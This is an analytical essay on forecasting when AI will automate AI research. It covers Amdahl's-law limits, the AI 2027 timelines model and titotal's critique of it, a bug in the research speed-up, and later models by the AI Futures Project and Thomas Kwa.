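The 26% figure is compatible with very different effects on the pace of research.

| What AI's 26% consists of | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Extra tasks of little value that people would otherwise have skipped | none |
| Tasks that people used to do, now completed in no time | 1.35-fold |
| The same, with AI also helping people do the rest 1.5 times as fast | 2-fold |

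In the first row, a team that used to do 100 tasks still does them at the old speed, but AI adds 35 more, such as extra charts and tests. AI then leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%. People often ask for more work like this when it takes less effort to do.

The second row follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. Even if AI does its part of a job instantly, people still need as long as before for the rest. With 74% of the work left to people, the speed-up is at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. The limit would be twofold if AI did half of the work and tenfold if it did 90%, so automating the last few tasks has a much larger effect than automating the first few.

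The third row depends on work that the 26% excludes. Collaboration ranges from a slightly useful suggestion to a draft that needs only a quick check, so converting the share above 90% into a speed requires knowing how much time the collaboration saves.

The tasks that people still do may slow down the rest of the research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in choosing goals. Running experiments faster does little to speed up research if people choose the wrong ones.

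That gap may be closing. Anthropic also tested Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, The Next Web reports. However, choosing the next step in a project is easier than deciding which project is worth starting.

The same count of agent workdays is consistent with almost no acceleration or a great deal, depending on how useful each workday is and on λ, the returns to research labour. With OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, the research workforce would be 4.1 times as large if an agent workday were as useful as a human one, but only 1.31 times as large if it were a tenth as useful. With λ at 0.5, the pace of progress would rise 2.0-fold in the first case and 1.1-fold in the second. With λ at the central estimate of 1.40, it would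 rise 7.2-fold or 1.5-fold.

Asking researchers how much faster they work avoids some of these conversions. Tokenfeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code* reports that 130 Anthropic employees estimated a fourfold boost on average, and that the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Code output had risen eightfold, but Anthropic thought this almost certainly overstated the gain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is cautious about such surveys because METR had previously found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to them.

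Even a true fourfold gain in labour may produce less than fourfold progress. If computing power has two thirds of the weight and labour one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's measure of OpenAI's research effort, and the number of chips stays the same, quadrupling labour multiplies total effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. This would fit Anthropic's view in August that its research was faster but not yet twice as fast.

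Partial automation still matters. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. A twofold speed-up over the next two years would produce four years of progress at the old pace, so full automation would arrive sooner.

The rise from 1% to 26% is in work that AI leads under human supervision, so extending it to 100% would not by itself give a date for full automation. A straight line reaches 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same two points passes 90% in early 2027 and 99% around the middle of that year, but never quite reaches 100%. A constant doubling time would have taken the share to 100% by November 2026. The share of fully autonomous work is closer to what full automation requires, but it was still zero in August, so there is no growth rate to extend.

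## The AI 2027 timelines model and its shrinking doubling times

Forecasters have more often extended the trend in METR's time horizons than the trend in the share of research that AI leads. The best-known forecast of this kind accompanied *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over all of a leading company's coding in March 2027 and is far better than people at every cognitive task about a year later. The timelines model behind it relies heavily on the argument from acceleration, because in almost half of its runs each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Within three months, critics showed that those runs gave nearly the same date no matter how capable AI was at the start.

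### How the model produces a date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this AI system as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The system doesn't have to be good at deciding what to research, so this milestone comes before full automation of AI research.

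The simpler of their two methods works like this:

1. Start from a time horizon of 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, could complete tasks of that length 80% of the time.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Eli Lifland's central value is 10 years of work and Nikola Jurkovic's is a month and a half, which are about 16 and 10 doublings away.
3. Choose the current doubling time, with a central value of 4.5 months.
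4. Choose a growth pattern. Lifland gives a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's figures are 50%, 40% and 10%.
5. Add up the doublings, then add about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough.
6. Shorten the total to allow for AI's help with research along the way.
7. Subtract about 1.2 months, because companies have better systems internally than the ones they have released.

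A computer repeats this thousands of times with different values, and the results form a distribution of dates.

In Lifland's central case, step 6 cuts the wait for the superhuman coder to about 52% of its original length. AI makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. Algorithms account for half of all progress, and the other half comes from computing power, which doesn't speed up. Overall progress therefore goes from 1.05 to 4.75 times its normal pace.

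The next table follows Lifland's central values through these steps for the two main growth patterns.

| | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a 10-year horizon (months) | 73 | 37 |
| With the cost and speed adjustment | 77 | 41 |
| After the research speed-up | 40 | 21 |
| Less the companies' internal lead | 39 | 20 |
| Arrival of the superhuman coder | July 2028 | December 2026 |

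Lifland's median for all runs combined was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. The median lies between the two dates in the table and is partly a compromise between two views of how AI progresses.

Lifland trusted the other method more. It starts by estimating when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then adds time for everything the benchmark leaves out, such as large codebases and vague instructions. Lifland's median with this method was December 2028, and a group of professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch arrived at 2032. After also considering factors outside the models, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

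### Ten times the first doubling

The 10% rule produces the same kind of geometric series as hyperbolic growth, with a growth exponent of about 0.15. If the first doubling takes time d, then n doublings take

10d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Ten doublings take 6.5 times as long as the first, twenty take 8.8 times as long, forty take 9.9 times, and infinitely many take exactly ten times. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in January 2029, even if AI doesn't help with research.

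Under the 10% rule, as on the hyperbola, disagreements about the threshold have little effect on the forecast. Lifland's 80% range for the horizon a superhuman coder needs runs from one month to 1,200 years, a 14,400-fold difference. With a constant doubling time, reaching the low end takes 42 months and the high end 104. Under the 10% rule, they take 28 and 41 months.

The trouble is that the same arithmetic applies to the starting point. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which a computational physicist published in June 2025 under the name titotal, turns the rule into an equation for the horizon H:

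H = H₀ × (1 − 0.1t/T₀)^(−6.58)

Here H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time and t is the time since the start. H becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = 10T₀, and H₀ has no effect on when that happens. For later dates the formula gives imaginary numbers.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The next table shows how long it takes to reach a 10-year horizon from different starting points, before any speed-up from AI research.

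| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time (months) | Each doubling 10% shorter (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12 | 55 | 33 |
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 milliseconds | 32 | 145 | 43 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 | 45 |

An AI system that can only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds can't do anything useful, yet under the 10% rule, it would be doing ten-year projects just eight months later than a system that starts with 15-minute tasks.

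Critics found this by running the model's own code. titotal reports that a Reddit user called mambo-12345 changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Peter Johnson ran the accelerating cases alone, with starting horizons of 15 milliseconds and four hours. These differ by a factor of almost a million, but the two distributions of dates were nearly the same.

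The peak and the median behaved differently because doubling times shrink in some of the model's runs but not in others. Moving the start to 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings. In runs with a constant doubling time, this adds more than 13 years before accounting for the research speed-up, but only eight months in the accelerating runs. The accelerating runs therefore stayed clustered around the same early date, while the others spread out over later decades.

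The research speed-up made the bunching worse. Its size depends on how much of the distance to the superhuman coder has been covered, not on what AI can do. A system that started with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds would therefore begin with the same 1.1-fold speed-up as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would shorten its wait by the same 48%.

Lifland at first defended the result. He argued that the medians in the test varied widely, from 2027 to 2035, and that the peak around 2027 was partly due to the model's assumption that growth in computing power and research staff will slow towards the end of the decade, which makes an arrival before then more likely. But he later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low.

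AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from late 2025, gives a fuller answer. If doublings get easier as the horizon grows, a system with a much shorter horizon should have a much longer doubling time. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore move the whole curve to a later date instead of keeping the 4.5-month doubling time. With a starting horizon of 15 milliseconds, the first doubling then takes two years, and the horizon becomes infinite after 20 years instead of 45 months.

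This is a good answer to the absurd cases, since a forecaster in 2025 knew both the horizon and roughly how fast it was doubling, and nobody needed a forecast for a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon. But it also confirms what the tests had shown, that under the 10% rule the model's estimate of how close AI is to the goal depends almost entirely on the doubling time and the 10%, and hardly at all on what AI can already do. Much of the peak in the published graph would have appeared whatever AI's current abilities were, so it is weaker evidence that AI was close to the goal than a reader might have thought.

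### Where the 10% came from

The date therefore depends heavily on the 10% figure, which had no uncertainty range in the original model. The next table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and changes only how much shorter each doubling is than the one before.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Time to a 10-year horizon (months) | Date of infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 | October 2062 |
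| 5% | 51 | October 2032 |
| 8% | 42 | December 2029 |
| 10% | 37 | January 2029 |
| 15% | 28 | October 2027 |
| 20% | 22 | February 2027 |

titotal objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen 10% without explaining why. Lifland later tried to check it against his own experience of programming. Without looking at what his answers would mean for the model, he estimated how much harder some increases in task length are than others. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last. Comparing the step from 1 to 4 weeks with the step from 1 to 4 years implied about 30%.

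By his own estimates, the 10% rule speeds up progress too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. AI Futures Project reports that Lifland expects substantial acceleration to begin at task lengths between weeks and months. Those tasks are much longer than METR could measure in 2025, so the part of the curve that matters most for the date depends on one programmer's intuition about projects that AI had not yet attempted. Lifland acknowledges that this is weak evidence but thinks there is little else to go on.

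### Reasons to expect shorter doublings

The original forecast gave several reasons for expecting shrinking doubling times, and titotal disputed all of them.

One reason was that METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and early 2025, compared with seven months since 2019. titotal replied that this could be a temporary jump or a switch to a faster but steady pace. AI Futures Project agrees that the speed-up is weak evidence.

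Another argument was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this favours the opposite conclusion. If an older model was released seven months after it was finished and a newer one after one month, they were finished six months further apart than they were released, so progress was slower than it looked. Lifland agreed and removed the argument.

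The main reason for making each doubling 10% shorter than the last was that long tasks resemble one another more than short ones do. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, or about half, so the guess matches the 10% rule. But titotal doubted the guess. An amateur with tutorials can often finish a week-long programming job, whereas a year-long project may need someone with years of experience. AI systems also learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones.

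AI Futures Project answered with a more careful version of an argument that METR's researchers had also made. If AI eventually does every coding task better than people do, however long the task, its time horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so to get there the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

Whether this is convincing depends on what a time horizon measures. Some people think it measures a task's inherent difficulty, perhaps by the number of steps. By that definition, even a very capable AI will fail once tasks are long enough, as titotal assumed in rejecting infinite horizons. But the AI Futures Project defines it relative to people. An AI gets as much time as a person would need, and a share of the company's computing power proportional to the share of its programmers who would do the task. An AI given a million-hour task therefore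 has a million hours to plan, check and correct its work, so one that is better than people at long projects might succeed more often as tasks get longer.

The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish a date. It implies that the curve must bend upwards somewhere between today's abilities and complete superiority over people, which would be equally true if the bend came in 2045. The AI Futures Project recognises that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, but considers a gradual bend more likely. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland says the method's two biggest limitations are that the shape of this curve is difficult to set and that people disagree wildly about how capable an AI has to be to automate coding.

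Lifland also says there that his belief in eventual acceleration hardly depends on past data. This makes the belief hard to refute with a few more data points, but it also means that a good fit to past data is not much of a reason to hold it. He has since raised his probability of some form of acceleration from 45% to about 90%.

### The fit to the past and the nine-month bug

A forecasting model can also run backwards. If its assumptions are right, it should roughly reproduce the years that have already happened.

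titotal tried this and found that the model's central accelerating run matched METR's record badly. The run with a constant doubling time was closer but still not a strong fit. The label "exponential" for that run was also misleading, since AI's help with research made it faster than exponential too.

When titotal ran the research speed-up backwards to 2022, progress fell to about 0.6 times the normal pace. That would mean AI had already made progress more than 60% faster over three years, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. A factor below 1 is also impossible if 1 means no help from AI.

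AI Futures Project traced this to a bug. Lifland had meant the extra speed that AI provides to grow exponentially, from 0.1 at the start to 7.5 at the end. The code instead applied exponential growth to the whole factor, from 1.1 to 8.5. Both versions start and end at the same place, but halfway through they differ greatly:

intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

in the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

The model had therefore far overestimated AI's contribution to progress in the middle years. Under Lifland's central values, the corrected formula cuts the wait to 65% of its original length instead of 52%. The accelerating run reaches a superhuman coder in May 2027 instead of December 2026, and the run with a constant doubling time reaches one in 2029 instead of 2028. Across all the runs, the correction moves the median about nine months later.

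It also improves the accelerating run's fit to the past, because AI's contribution can no longer fall below zero. A rough calculation shows why. For the horizon to grow from GPT-3's two seconds or so to 15 minutes, the 10% rule on its own gives 5.7 years, and a constant 4.5-month doubling time gives 3.3. It actually took a little under five years. The AI Futures Project admits that the good fit was partly luck, since nobody had run this check before publication, and it doesn't regard GPT-3's two seconds as a meaningful measurement.

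Running the model backwards was the most useful part of the critique because it exposed a mistake that anyone could confirm, whereas nobody could have settled by argument whether AI would make research 8.5 times as fast.

### Other curves through the same points

A model that fits past data may still be wrong about the future. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. The first followed the same kind of rule as *AI 2027*, with each doubling taking 8.4% less time than the last. In the second, the number of doublings was a quadratic function of time, so growth kept speeding up but the time horizon never became infinite. Both curves had three adjustable parameters and fit the data almost equally well. By 2030, the first predicts an infinite time horizon and the second predicts one of a few months.

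titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving more weight to some data points than to others, without endorsing any of them.

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* accelerating run | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doubling at the faster recent pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
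| Quadratic acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Constant doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at a 10-hour horizon | never | never |

The top curve reaches both thresholds at about the same time, while METR's long-run trend reaches them four years apart. The agreement within each of the top two rows depends on the choice of curve, so those rows alone make the date look better determined than it is.

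The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have fit on the group's own blog. It argues in its defence that people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, such as whether to spend years on a law degree, and that a flawed model combined with judgment is better than judgment alone. titotal advises choosing plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project agrees, but adds that such plans also have to work if advanced AI arrives soon.

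titotal had a separate complaint about the graph that made the forecast famous. It showed a single curve rising steeply through METR's data, with a caption saying that each doubling was 15% easier, and it didn't come from the timelines model at all. The AI Futures Project apologised and later found that the graph had a bug of its own, which shortened each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead of each doubling of the horizon.

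Members of the group had pointed out that new AI systems landed near this curve and called this weak evidence for their forecast. The group now notes that its actual model predicted lower horizons for 2025, so the new systems would have looked even further ahead of the model's predictions. But it accepts that such results mostly show how fast horizons are doubling, not whether the doubling time is shrinking.

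The preferred method, which used a benchmark and gaps, had these problems too. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, but had to assume its ceiling. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it was close to the scores AI had already reached, which would mean AI never matched the best humans. The simulation also used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment, and the fitted curve was only one influence on those dates. The AI Futures Project agreed that the benchmark step served little purpose and dropped it from its later work.

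### How far the corrections moved the forecast

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, partly because of Peter Johnson's criticisms. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which delayed the time-horizon method's median by 13 months. Lifland also let acceleration begin at longer horizons instead of only at the start, which added five months. Treating the 10% figure as uncertain added only one month. In all, the revision moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029.

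With the research speed-up also corrected, the median became November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. AI Futures Project calls this change substantial but normal for a young field.

About 22 of the 27 months came from how the model handled research, and few came from weakening the 10% rule, so the assumed curve was not the only reason for the early dates. The curve still had a large effect on the near-term probability. For the May version, before the later correction, Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at roughly 25% to 40%. They thought the chance would still be above 10% for someone who rejected the shrinking doubling times but accepted everything else.

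These numbers summarize the dispute more fairly than either the original peak or titotal's verdict that the model was "bad". A forecaster who thinks doublings may well get easier should give that possibility some weight, which makes early dates more likely. But the extra probability comes from the forecaster's opinion about the curve, so the resulting cluster of dates is not a second, independent reason to expect an explosion soon.

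### The forecast against events up to late 2026

With Lifland's original central values, the accelerating run reaches a superhuman coder in early December 2026. No company has shown a system that meets the definition of one. That is evidence against only this version of the forecast, because the corrected accelerating run reaches that point in May 2027 and the runs with a constant doubling time do so even later.

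The model's predictions of time horizons have held up much better than its predicted arrival date. For April 2026, the central runs of the original model give an 80% horizon of 2.1 hours with a constant doubling time and 4.2 hours with shrinking doubling times. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared that month, had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Correcting the research bug lowers the two predictions to 1.8 and 2.5 hours, both below the real figure. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since 2025.

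The same data can support different trends depending on where the forecaster starts counting. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, horizons had been doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend at the time. Counting from the model's publication on 1 April, the doubling time was just over five months. (The AI Futures Project puts it at about four, but counts one month too few.)

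The group has also compared the whole *AI 2027* scenario with events. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. It judged the scenario's account of early 2026, which was about the automation of coding, very accurate. The scenario wrongly predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by the middle of the year, and, judging by one survey, it overestimated how prominent a public issue AI would become.

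More than a year after the forecast, progress is running at 75% of the predicted pace, which is a good result for a technology forecast. The group calculates that, at this pace, AI would reach a slightly easier milestone, the "Automated Coder", in mid-2027. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all of its human software engineers. At 60% of the predicted pace, it would arrive in early 2028.

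This calculation stretches out the scenario's timeline but keeps its pattern of acceleration, so it assumes that the acceleration is still to come, which events so far can't confirm. Twenty months after the model's start, without any speed-up in research, the 10% rule gives an 80% horizon of 12 hours and a constant doubling time gives 5.4 hours. That 2.2-fold difference is well within the errors of recent measurements. Progress would therefore look roughly on schedule whether the horizon was on course to become infinite in January 2029 or had no blow-up date.

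The forecasters' dates have moved in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out, its lead author, Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028 for the superhuman coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Lifland had set his overall median for the superhuman coder at 2030, later than the December 2028 his preferred method produced, because he suspected that the model contained mistakes he hadn't found. He thinks the 2030 date now looks better than the earlier one.

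## Later forecasting models and the assumptions that move their dates

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* timelines model with one that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Most of that change came from corrections to the model. In November 2026, the group forecast that AI would probably be able to do all of AI research sometime in 2027, a change based mostly on evidence from inside one company, Anthropic.

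### Three stages from coding to superintelligence

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

The first ends with the Automated Coder, which can do all of a company's coding. As in the earlier model, the forecast extends the trend in METR's time horizons to a guessed threshold. It adjusts for AI's help with research, slower growth in chips and staff, and the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder than the last.

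In the second stage, AI acquires what the group calls research taste, the judgment needed to set a direction, choose the most useful experiments and learn from the results. An AI that can write any program still wastes computing power if it runs the wrong experiments. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. AI research is then fully automated, because people have nothing left to contribute. The stage is short if AI's taste is already good when the Automated Coder arrives or if it improves quickly, and longer if a shortage of computing power for experiments cancels much of the benefit of faster coding.

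The third stage is the intelligence explosion. It first produces "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It then produces superintelligence, which is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. Some simulated runs go from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months. In others, the explosion stalls, and superintelligence arrives only once more chips are available.

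### Whether better judgment alone could sustain an explosion

In the fastest runs, each doubling of AI's effect on the speed of research takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. The group calls this a taste-only singularity. It happens only if AI's taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

The model estimates the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, called b, from three quantities:

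- how much more value a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median researcher does
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) grows
- how quickly ideas get harder to find.

A taste-only singularity happens if b is below 1, much as the simple growth law reaches infinity if the returns ratio is above 1.

With Lifland's median parameters, b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and there is no taste-only singularity. But the parameters are very uncertain, and b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations. In 17% it is below 0.7, roughly the value that the *AI 2027* scenario's takeoff model assumed.

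If each doubling takes b times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first when b is 1.2, but 3.2 times as long when b is 0.7. The first three doublings together take 3.6 times as long as the first when b is 1.2 and 2.2 times as long when b is 0.7, so b matters much less at the start.

A fast transition can happen without a taste-only singularity, because the supply of chips also grows and better coding still helps a little. With Lifland's parameters, superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making hardware.

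Early arrival and strong acceleration also go together in the simulations. Among runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have a lower b than the old model, about twice the share among all runs. This partly reflects the group's assumption that AI that improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research taste. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the link was right. If automation came later, companies would have far more computing power by then, which could make the explosion faster.

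The model's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030 with Lifland's parameters. His own median was mid-2032, because he again allowed for undiscovered mistakes and also for possible data shortages. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029.

### The parameter that moves the date by 21 years

These dates depend heavily on the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much more or less progress each doubling of the time horizon needs than the one before. If the factor is 1, every doubling takes the same percentage growth in effective compute. Doublings get harder if it is above 1 and easier if it is below 1. The 10% rule in the *AI 2027* model is an example of a factor below 1. The factor applies to effective compute instead of calendar time, so a slowdown in chips or software research also slows the growth of the time horizon.

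Suppose an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of 125 years of work, the median in one version of the model. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 49 minutes, about 18 doublings short. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and that effective compute grows at a steady rate.

| Growth factor | Total, compared with the first doubling | Time to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
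| 0.8 | 4.9 times | 1.8 years |
| 0.9 | 8.5 times | 3.2 years |
| 0.95 | 12 times | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 18 times | 6.8 years |
| 1.05 | 28 times | 10.5 years |

The full model spreads the dates further apart. It projects that growth in chips and staff will slow, so any doublings left for the 2030s take longer than the table implies. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by METR's Thomas Kwa, notes that the growth factor alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

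The factor matters less if progress is already fast. In December 2025, Kokotajlo set it to 1 and kept his other parameters, which delayed his forecast date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030. Shrinking doubling times and a steady but faster pace can therefore produce almost the same early date. Kokotajlo, like Hilton, leaned towards reinforcement learning as the explanation for the recent speedup and expected the pace to slow again.

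### A model without time horizons

Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the growth factor. His own model, from February 2026, leaves them out and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its main equation is

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L the number of human researchers, C the computing power and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β has the same role as in the basic growth law. Researchers work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as many researchers, the same factor as in Amdahl's law.

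The share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, grows, approaching but never reaching 100%. Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and half of the work in January 2026, and that going from 50% to 73% takes between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in effective compute.

The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032, and a rough calculation with middle values shows why. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes about a two-millionfold increase in effective compute. In early 2026, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, the increase takes 5.7 years and ends in late 2031.

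The near date therefore depends little on acceleration. In Kwa's simulations, software efficiency grows very fast but slower than exponentially, because research gets harder and inputs grow more slowly, which offsets the help from automation. Most runs still produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035. Someone who rejects shrinking doubling times could therefore accept this model and expect enormous changes within a decade.

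Its dates are also more stable than those of the AI Futures Model. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, the median is 2034. The median passes 2036 only if the difficulty of new ideas and the slowness of automation are both near the unfavourable ends of their ranges.

Kwa's simple model doesn't treat research taste separately, so it can't predict what happens after AI overtakes the best researchers, and it assumes that better taste alone can't cause a singularity. The parameters are mostly educated guesses, and Kwa doubts that the model can be tested against earlier years, because AI did so little research before 2025. The model's range of dates may be narrow because the ranges for its eight guesses are narrow, and Kwa has acknowledged that he is more uncertain overall than the model's output suggests.

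### Whether measured speed-ups rule out the slow cases

Kwa argued that forecasters may already have evidence against dates as late as 2049. The AI Futures Model put the "uplift" from AI at the start of 2026 at 1.6, meaning that AI helped as much as having 1.6 times as many software engineers. In Kwa's model, this corresponds to automating 37.5% of the work. If the share a year earlier was at most 20%, automation is advancing fast enough that, on an S-shaped curve, AI would be doing 95% of the research by the time its horizon reached 14 years, well short of the 125 years in the AI Futures Model. That should bring the slowest cases forward to about 2045 or earlier.

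An AI Futures Model author was sceptical, saying that forecasters had very little evidence about the current uplift and even less that automation would follow this particular curve. Kwa accepted that hard data were missing and that the curve might be less steep later than it had been so far.

The exchange also revealed that the uplift figure on the model's website should have been 1.8, not 1.6. Using 1.8 in Kwa's calculation lowers the required horizon from 14 years to about one. This strengthens his case against the slowest dates, but it also shows that a small error in a guessed number changes the answer more than tenfold. Both sides agreed that by the end of 2026, with better measurements, uplift might be a better basis for forecasts than time horizons.

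### Which revisions came from evidence

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had adopted uplift as its preferred measure, one of several changes to the model that year. These changes moved the forecast dates much less than new evidence did.

| Revision | Change in the forecast | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later | Corrections to the model |
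| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | New evidence |
| August 2026 | Dates slightly earlier | New methods, with little net effect |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, where Kokotajlo's median had been the end of 2028 | METR's investigation of Anthropic |

The December revision moved the arrival of a superhuman coder in Lifland's central case from early 2027 to the end of 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to assuming a smaller contribution from AI before coding is fully automated. Another year came from including the computing power needed for experiments, and another from expecting slower growth in chips and staff. Changes in parameters added the last year, including 0.6 years because time horizons had grown more slowly than expected. Only that part, about an eighth of the total delay,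 was a direct response to measurements of AI.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project said it had moved its dates earlier in response to new evidence. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts moved by similar amounts. In December, Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, but METR's longest measured 50% horizon about doubled between December and February.

The August version dated the Automated Coder in three ways, using time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift. AI Futures Project explains the uplift method with a simple calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20-fold uplift. The extra speed would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

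This method depends less on how the goal is defined than time-horizon forecasts do. Raising the threshold from 20-fold to 32-fold delays the date by only 3.5 months, whereas forecasters' guesses about the required horizon differ by factors of thousands. The starting value matters more, since the date moves to early 2029 if the uplift in August was 1.3 instead of 2.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the parameters and all three methods use the same model of how fast AI improves and how much it speeds up research. The group acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views when choosing the parameters.

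The August version also accounted for the time needed to train a new model before software improvements take effect. This kind of delay removes the blow-up date from the growth law, and including it made very fast transitions less likely. But preliminary results from a test of research taste led Lifland to expect taste to improve faster, which had the opposite effect.

In the discussion of the August update, a reader asked why Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were not converging, given that they had the same model and data. AI Futures Project conceded that the lasting gap was somewhat concerning. Part of it came from different parameter estimates, such as how fast research taste improves. For the Automated Coder, Lifland guessed that the biggest difference outside the model was intuition. AI Futures Project explains that progress in coding agents feels to Kokotajlo as if it leads to an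 Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while to Lifland it feels slower.

### The November revision

METR's investigation of Anthropic brought the forecasts closer together. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's central estimate was that the company's progress had sped up 1.9-fold, from about 15 points a year on its internal capabilities index to about 29. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about test difficulty. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

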